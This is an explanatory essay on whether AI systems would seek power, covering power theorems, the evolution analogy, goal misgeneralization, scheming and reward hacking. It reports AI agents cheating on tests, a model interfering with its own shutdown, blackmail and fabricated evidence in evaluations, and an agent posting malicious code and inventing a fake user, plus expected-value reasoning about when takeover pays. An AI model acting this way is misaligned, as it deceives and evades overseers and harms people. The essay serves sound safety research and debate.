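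### Power without counting states

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025), also a philosopher, neither counts states nor assumes unrelated values. The paper measures power by the range of probabilities an agent can bring about.

Suppose there are three possible outcomes. From a weak position, an agent can raise the chance of any one of them to 50 percent, leaving 25 percent for each of the others. From a strong position, it can raise the chance of any one to 80 percent, leaving the others 10 percent each. Every agent that maximises expected utility does better from the strong position, and would take some risk to reach it, unless it is indifferent between all three outcomes. An agent that cares about only one outcome would accept up to a 37.5 percent risk of losing all chance of that outcome, since 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5.

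Survival fits this account, and we don't need to count end states to show it. If an agent has the option of staying on and doing nothing, then by staying on it can bring about whatever would have happened without it, and usually much more. Gallow could reply that being on but idle is not the same world as being off, and that an agent might care about the difference. Some conceivable agents would, but the difference hardly matters for a chess player or a paperclip maker.

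Most real choices are harder to rank, because each option makes some things possible and rules out others. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all situations by power can predict which one a randomly chosen agent will prefer. In a case with four possible outcomes, one agent can rule out any one of them, and another can make any one of them three times as likely as each of the others. The table gives each agent's best chance of getting an outcome it likes.

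| | Can rule out one outcome | Can favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Resulting chances | 0 for one, 1/3 for each of the others | 1/2 for one, 1/6 for each of the others |
| Agent that likes only one outcome | 33% | 50% |
| Agent that dislikes only one outcome | 100% | 83% |

An agent that is hard to please needs the power to bring about one of the few outcomes it would accept, while an agent that is easy to please needs the power to prevent the few it would not. Unless we know which kind of agent we face, we can't rank positions by power in a way that predicts which one it will choose.

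This difficulty disappears when an agent can gain *absolute power*, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent that maximises expected utility could do better, whether it is easy or hard to please, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Instrumental convergence therefore predicts more about an AI that has a realistic chance of such power than about one that lives among many others of similar power, where seeking more is risky and may mean giving up other things it wants.

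### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad's broadest objection is that an agent may not pursue a goal that would be useful to it, or may pursue it without going to catastrophic lengths. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank, even with no risk of arrest, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law. The argument for catastrophe requires agents to seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Gallow similarly argues that becoming a billionaire would be useful to most people but worth the effort to few.

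Whether seizing control would serve an AI's goals depends heavily on the circumstances. Suppose an AI expects to achieve 60 percent of what it wants by cooperating with people. Seizing control would give it 100 percent if it succeeded and nothing if it failed, so it should try only if its chance of success is above 60 percent. If cooperation gave it 95 percent, that chance would have to be above 95 percent. If the AI also counted the harm to people as a loss of 50 percentage points, even a successful takeover would be worth only 50 percent, less than it would get by cooperating, so it should never try.

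So the theorems support the claim that power is useful, but this is not enough to infer that an agent would attempt a takeover. That also depends on its chance of success, what it can get by cooperating, and how much it minds the harm. Tarsney's result about near-absolute power makes that inference look easier for an AI far stronger than everyone else, since its chance of success would be high, but it still matters how much the AI minds the harm.

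One agent's gain in power need not be another's loss. Tarsney describes friends ordering a pizza who would all go along with any topping one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and will not give way. Gallow notes that even then, eliminating humans could leave an agent with fewer choices, because humans create many of the decisions it faces.

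### Where the agent's goals come from

A silicon agent and a biological one in the same position would face the same rivals and the same odds. Another of Thorstad's objections does depend on how the agent came about. Turner and colleagues' theorem counts rearrangements of an agent's goals, but an agent acts on the goals it has. A person might value helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values would produce a robber, but that does not mean this person nearly became one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list greatly increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime, but makes the person no more likely to commit one.

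Turner and colleagues concede that counting every rearrangement of a goal equally is a choice, that some rearrangements are more likely in practice than others, and that designers try to specify good rewards. They add that it may still be hard to find rewards that do not encourage harmful power-seeking. The theorem can therefore show that keeping options open is rewarded in an environment under most rearrangements of a goal, but predicting what an agent will do also requires an account of how it gets its goals.

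For an AI, that account is mostly about training, so a difference in mechanism can matter here although it didn't earlier. Thorstad expects a system with a good capacity for moral learning, trained in reasonably well-chosen environments, to conclude that being switched off is better than disempowering humanity. To illustrate, Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused with sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model had learned which answer people consider right. It is weaker evidence about what a planning agent would do, since an agent can know what people value without sharing those values. The orthogonality thesis allows for that possibility but does not show that it is probable.

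Training could also produce an agent that dislikes seeking power in itself. Tarsney argues that if we know nothing about an agent's basic preferences, such a dislike is no more likely than a liking, so the two roughly cancel out. Developers do know something about those preferences, because they choose the training and can test the result. Researchers have reported that some language models interfered with their own shutdown in experiments, but the cause could be an instrumental reason, imitation of human writing or a flaw in the reward.

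Gallow and Bostrom disagree about whether catastrophe is the *default* outcome, which raises the question of whether more than half of all goals favour seizing power. A developer about to release a system needs to know how likely that system is to seek power. Tarsney says that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about, and that a much lower chance might be too. That chance depends on the goals that a particular kind of training tends to produce, and counting all the goals an agent could have had won't reveal it.

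## Human evolution as evidence about AI training

Natural selection shaped human brains by favouring whatever left more descendants, yet most people want other things, such as good food, friends and interesting work. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI trained on an objective will similarly probably end up wanting something else, and that a superhuman AI with such goals would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Theorems about randomly chosen goals don't show which goals training tends to produce, and the comparison with evolution is the best-known attempt to answer that question.

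### What evolution selected for and what people want

A squirrel that hides nuts is more likely to survive the winter, but it probably doesn't know that winter is coming. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online material, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a squirrel could in principle hide nuts as part of a plan to have offspring. That would require a brain that understood winter, hunger and mating. Squirrels' ancestors had to survive winter without such a brain, so selection favoured a simple urge to hide nuts.

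Human taste has a similar history. Sweet food used to be nutritious, and genes could more easily link pleasure to sweetness than to an understanding of nutrition. Once people could manufacture sweets, they could satisfy their craving for sweetness without getting the nutrition.

The same happened with reproduction itself. Sperm and egg banks gave people a chance to have hundreds of offspring, but hardly anyone took it. On another page of that material, about why an AI might not want what it was trained for, Yudkowsky and Soares describe an informal online poll. It asked people whether they would pay a dollar to have a million children born, each carrying one of the payer's chromosomes. An ordinary child gets 23 chromosomes from each parent, so this would spread as much of the payer's DNA as having about 43,000 children. (Yudkowsky and Soares divide by 46 and get half that number.) About 49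 percent of more than 1,500 people said no. The poll is not serious evidence, because the respondents were mostly Yudkowsky's followers and the offer came from "a shady superbeing", but someone who wanted only to spread their genes would have said yes.

### Genomes and networks

The AI researcher Quintin Pope thinks this history provides no evidence about the goals of AI systems. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Pope distinguishes two processes that the comparison treats as one. Natural selection changes a genome, which sets up a brain and influences what that brain finds rewarding. The brain then learns from experience, and what it learns is lost at death unless culture passes it on. At two updates a second, a brain changes about 1.2 billion times in twenty years, while selection acts once. *Gradient descent*, the procedure that trains neural networks, directly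 adjusts the connections that produce a network's behaviour.

On this view, ancient and modern humans are separate training runs. People today eat ice cream as children, find it rewarding and learn to want more. They don't first encounter it after growing up on the savannah. Showing that a trained system changes its behaviour in a new environment requires training a system in one environment and then observing the same system in another.

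Pope imagines a carmaker whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers learn nothing about their own cars from these explosions. The objection rests entirely on a difference in mechanism, like the argument that we shouldn't expect an electronic cash register to ring if it has no bell.

Another difference is that AI training has designers. Nobody watched early humans and changed their rewards when they began to like the wrong things. The essay *selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* therefore compares training to breeding animals for a chosen trait. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human ratings, made a similar comparison in 2022. He thought that humans bred for friendliness and obedience would probably be friendly and obedient in the range of situations people face now, though this might stop being true at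 abilities far beyond those of present humans.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that selection and gradient descent work differently, but argue that the differences make things worse. Their essay *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* notes that the human genome holds about 750 megabytes. That was too small for a complete guide to when betraying a friend would be advantageous, so it was simpler for selection to produce people who really cared about their friends. Gradient descent has much more room. The 405 billion connection strengths of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, over a thousand times as much as the genome. A network of that size could learn many separate rules for seeming friendly.

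This is a reasonable ground for doubting that AI systems will come to value friendship by the route humans took, but it also weakens the original comparison. If the two processes differ so much that gradient descent will not reproduce human friendship, we can't learn from human contraception how often gradient descent will miss its target. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu object that the book offers the evolutionary analogy instead of evidence. That is a fair criticism of the analogy, but Yudkowsky and Soares also have an argument that does not depend on it.

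### Keys and chests

An AI trained to paint a barn red might come to care about red barns, but it might instead like bright colours, smooth arm movements or approving looks from the owner. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that any of these motives could get the barn painted.

In one example, an agent has eight minutes in a maze with keys and chests. Picking up a key takes a minute. Opening a chest also takes a minute and uses up a key. The designers reward only the opening of chests. In training, each maze has three keys and ten chests. One possible agent wants to open chests, while another wants keys above all and opens chests only when no keys are left to pick up. Both collect three keys and open three chests in six minutes, so both earn a reward of 3.

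| What the agent wants | Chests opened in training (3 keys, 10 chests) | Chests opened later (10 keys, 3 chests) |
|---|---|---|
| To open chests | 3 | 3 |
| Keys first, chests second | 3 | 0 |

In the later mazes, the second agent spends all eight minutes picking up keys. Its skills still work, but it uses them for a goal its designers never rewarded. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a neural network on a simple video game of this kind, with more chests than keys. When they moved the network to mazes with more keys than chests, it collected many more keys than it could use.

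Pope's point about separate training runs does not apply here, because the same network played in both kinds of maze. No genome is involved either. If two motives lead to the same behaviour in every training situation, they earn the same reward, so the reward cannot favour one over the other. This is true of gradient descent, natural selection, dog breeding, and an employer who judges a new employee by three months of good behaviour on probation. It happens because the problem set by the training has more than one solution.

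Designers can change that problem. If they add some mazes with ten keys and three chests, the agent that prefers keys earns no reward there, and training will push it towards chests. Evolution had no designers to make such changes. But designers can only add situations that they can think of and stage, and it is hard to stage a convincing opportunity to escape human control. Watching and correcting an agent therefore narrows its possible motives most where people can test its behaviour most easily.

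This shows that the intended motive is not guaranteed, but not that the wrong motive is likely. A network in this maze could plausibly learn to value keys because, during training, every key led to a reward but only three chests in ten did. A learning process that attaches value to whatever reliably comes before a reward would favour keys. A different process, or one that began with some understanding of what chests are for, might favour chests. The motive the agent acquires therefore depends on inductive bias, and hence on how the system learns.

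### Counting the motives that fit

One way to predict what training will produce, without studying its inductive bias, is to count the goals that would lead an AI to behave well. In a 2023 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined *scheming*, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can gain power later. An AI with almost any long-term goal could have a reason to scheme, since good behaviour would get it deployed with its goal intact. Far fewer goals would make an AI behave well for the reasons its developers intended. According to the *counting argument*, we should therefore take seriously the possibility that training will produce a schemer. Carlsmith gave the argument some weight but did not treat it as a proof.

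Nora Belrose and Pope replied in 2024 that the same reasoning would show that neural networks cannot generalise. For example, the small network that learned to add modulo 113 was trained without about 8,900 of the sums, each of which has 113 possible answers. The number of complete answer tables that fit its training data has more than 18,000 digits, and only one of those tables is entirely correct. Someone who treated all the tables as equally likely would have expected the network to do no better than chance on new sums, but it got nearly all of them right.

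Defenders of counting arguments replied that one should count settings of a network's connections instead of the functions they produce. Many more settings produce simple functions than complicated ones, so this count doesn't predict that networks fail to generalise. That seems right, but it turns the argument into a claim about inductive bias, which counting was supposed to replace. The argument now depends on how many settings lead to each motive and how training moves among them, and nobody has measured either for a large model.

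Belrose and Pope's reply is also limited, because the fact that networks generalise refutes the naive count but does not show that they will generalise to the motive we want. Addition is the simplest rule that fits all the training sums, so a preference for simple rules leads to the right answer, though the network still needed regularization to get past memorising. It is much less clear that "help the user" is a simpler motive than "get a high rating".

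### When the grader rewards the wrong thing

So far, the designers' reward was right in every training maze, but rewards are often wrong in some training cases. Suppose people rate 1,000 pairs of answers. In 950 pairs they prefer the more helpful answer, and in the other 50 they prefer one that flatters them. A model that always gives the more helpful answer gets the preferred rating 950 times, while a model that gives whatever people will rate highly gets it 1,000 times. The reward now distinguishes the two motives, and it favours the wrong one, seeking high ratings, over being helpful.

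*Reward gaming*, also called reward hacking, means earning a high score by exploiting the way the score works. The pressure towards it comes from the problem, as when a test's scoring rewards guessing, and would act on any learner. Whether a particular system learns to game its reward depends on whether it ever finds the exploit, since training can't reinforce behaviour that never occurs.

Current systems do find exploits. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes an agent that was supposed to repair faulty software but instead downloaded a newer version of the program, in which the fault was already fixed, and read the solution there. Before the main training, the developers had another agent look for ways to cheat, and kept closing the gaps until it found no more. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on another company's training, lists 305 fixes made to 114 collections of training tasks during training. One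 collection had revealed the names of hidden tests, and another contained the correct repair in its change history. A set of MiMo's coding tasks also had solutions within the agent's reach, though MiMo's cheating agent may not have checked that set.

Developers do watch for exploits and correct them, as critics of the evolutionary analogy say they can. But they have had to fix many, and they can fix only the ones they notice. More capable models may find exploits that their graders can't recognise.

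Christiano made this worry public in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, where he spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that by takeover he meant AI systems pursuing their own goals without people being able to stop them any longer. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that he attributed the danger to training that rewards high scores rather than genuine help. His example was a Claude agent in a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. It posted malicious code to complete its task, then invented a second user to persuade the software's maintainers that the code was acceptable.

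That incident fits the theory that training had rewarded getting the task done by any means, but one incident can't rule out other causes, such as imitation of dishonest people. The coin flip is Christiano's judgment and does not come from an experiment. In the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he estimated the risk over the next year at closer to 10 percent than 1 percent. He had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself. According to Patel's summary, he also expects better graders and fixes for exploits to help for the next few generations of models, but he doesn't give any single current approach better than even odds of controlling a superintelligence.

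### What models learn from cheating

In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a model that learned to cheat on realistic programming tasks also began to behave badly in other ways, including sabotaging safety research. This mostly did not happen when they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated both findings with Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They trained it on 103 programming problems whose tests they had altered so that a correct program would fail. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected answers into the code, and its instructions hinted at both tricks. By the end of training it cheated nearly every time. The researchers then put it in unrelated situations, including one where it could blackmail somebody to stop the introduction of an AI monitoring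 system and another where it could invent evidence against a colleague to gain influence.

Models that had learned to cheat behaved worse in these situations than models trained on problems with no exploits. But when the instructions had described cheating as acceptable, models that learned to cheat scored about as well as models that never had. The reward favoured cheating in both groups of cheaters, but the cheating generalised differently.

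The instructions arguably changed the problem, because cheating then meant doing as one was told. Jose and Stastny avoided this in a further experiment that used the ordinary instructions. They first trained the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented cheating as a useful way to help developers find weaknesses, after which it spoke well of cheating even when challenged. They then gave it the same programming problems. It became more misaligned than models that learned to cheat without the documents, with combined misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. The training task and reward were the same, so the difference came from what the model had learned beforehand.

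Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened an existing association between cheating and bad character instead of replacing it. Documents that linked cheating to new ethical views had no existing association to overcome, and they did shape the resulting model as intended. No one could have predicted this pattern from human evolution, because it depends on the model having been trained on a lot of text about cheats before it started cheating.

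The remedy may also be less reliable than it looks. Jose and Stastny cite another team that found the permissive instructions had no measurable benefit in the models it tested. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common remedies can hide this kind of misalignment until a particular context triggers it. So a model that passes every test may be like the agent in the first set of mazes, whose preference for keys had not yet made any difference.

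### How human-like the motives must be

Even if training produces strange motives, catastrophe does not necessarily follow. Shortly before taking a job at Anthropic, Carlsmith wrote a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He doubts both that AIs' motives will be as alien as they expect and that safety requires those motives to be human.

On the first point, Carlsmith notes that a language model learns what honesty and helpfulness mean from human text early in its training, before anyone starts to reward it. This makes it more likely that these concepts will shape its motives. Natural selection could not make people want genetic fitness as such, because until recently nobody had the concept. In an online answer about AIs trained on human data, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this early learning helps, but not by much. In their comparison, monkeys at typewriters are far more likely to produce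 the first act of *Hamlet* than all of Shakespeare, but they will still fail. The comparison treats the right motives as a tiny target that training hits only by luck. But training is not random typing, and the size of the target depends on what the AI has to do.

Carlsmith's main argument is that developers can make that target larger. If they handed the whole future to an AI and let it pursue its own long-term goals without correction, even a small error in those goals could be disastrous. But developers can aim for an AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power, which leaves much more room for error. Image classifiers, for example, make some mistakes that no human would make, but people can still rely on them for many purposes.

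For this kind of safety, the motives that matter most are about actions rather than distant outcomes. For example, an AI can refuse to tell a lie now even if that means more lies are told later. Such a motive can differ in its details from human conscience, as long as it leads the AI to refuse in the dangerous situations it actually meets.

The book argues that an AI with a complicated mixture of desires will probably have at least one it can never fully satisfy, so it will always have a use for more resources. Carlsmith answers that this gives the AI one reason to take over, which other motives may outweigh. It might dislike the methods required or fear the consequences of failing. One unlimited desire is enough to outweigh these motives only if taking over is so easy that it has almost no drawbacks. Yudkowsky and Soares generally assume an AI that can take over that easily, while Carlsmith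 is more concerned with earlier systems that could help with safety research.

They also disagree about what the behaviour of current systems shows. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a truly helpful AI and one with odd drives would both be helpful in ordinary cases, so the evidence has to come from unusual ones, such as tests in which Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail. Carlsmith replies that anyone who learns from bad behaviour in unfamiliar situations should also learn from the many cases of good behaviour in them. When AI systems have misbehaved, they have mostly done so for recognisable reasons, such as finishing a task, and not to pursue some alien long-term goal. Both points are sound. Good behaviour in familiar situations is weak evidence about motives, for the same reason that the first mazes could not separate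 the two agents, but good behaviour in new situations is real evidence.

Carlsmith does not think this settles the matter. Companies will want some AI systems to pursue long-term results, and a rule against certain actions gets in the way. An AI told to make as much money as possible without breaking the law has a reason to look for profitable schemes that are barely legal. The stranger its motives, the harder it is for people to predict which schemes it will count as forbidden. Carlsmith is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that such systems would refuse to seize power, but still calls relying on them "extremely dangerous" once they are smarter than humans.
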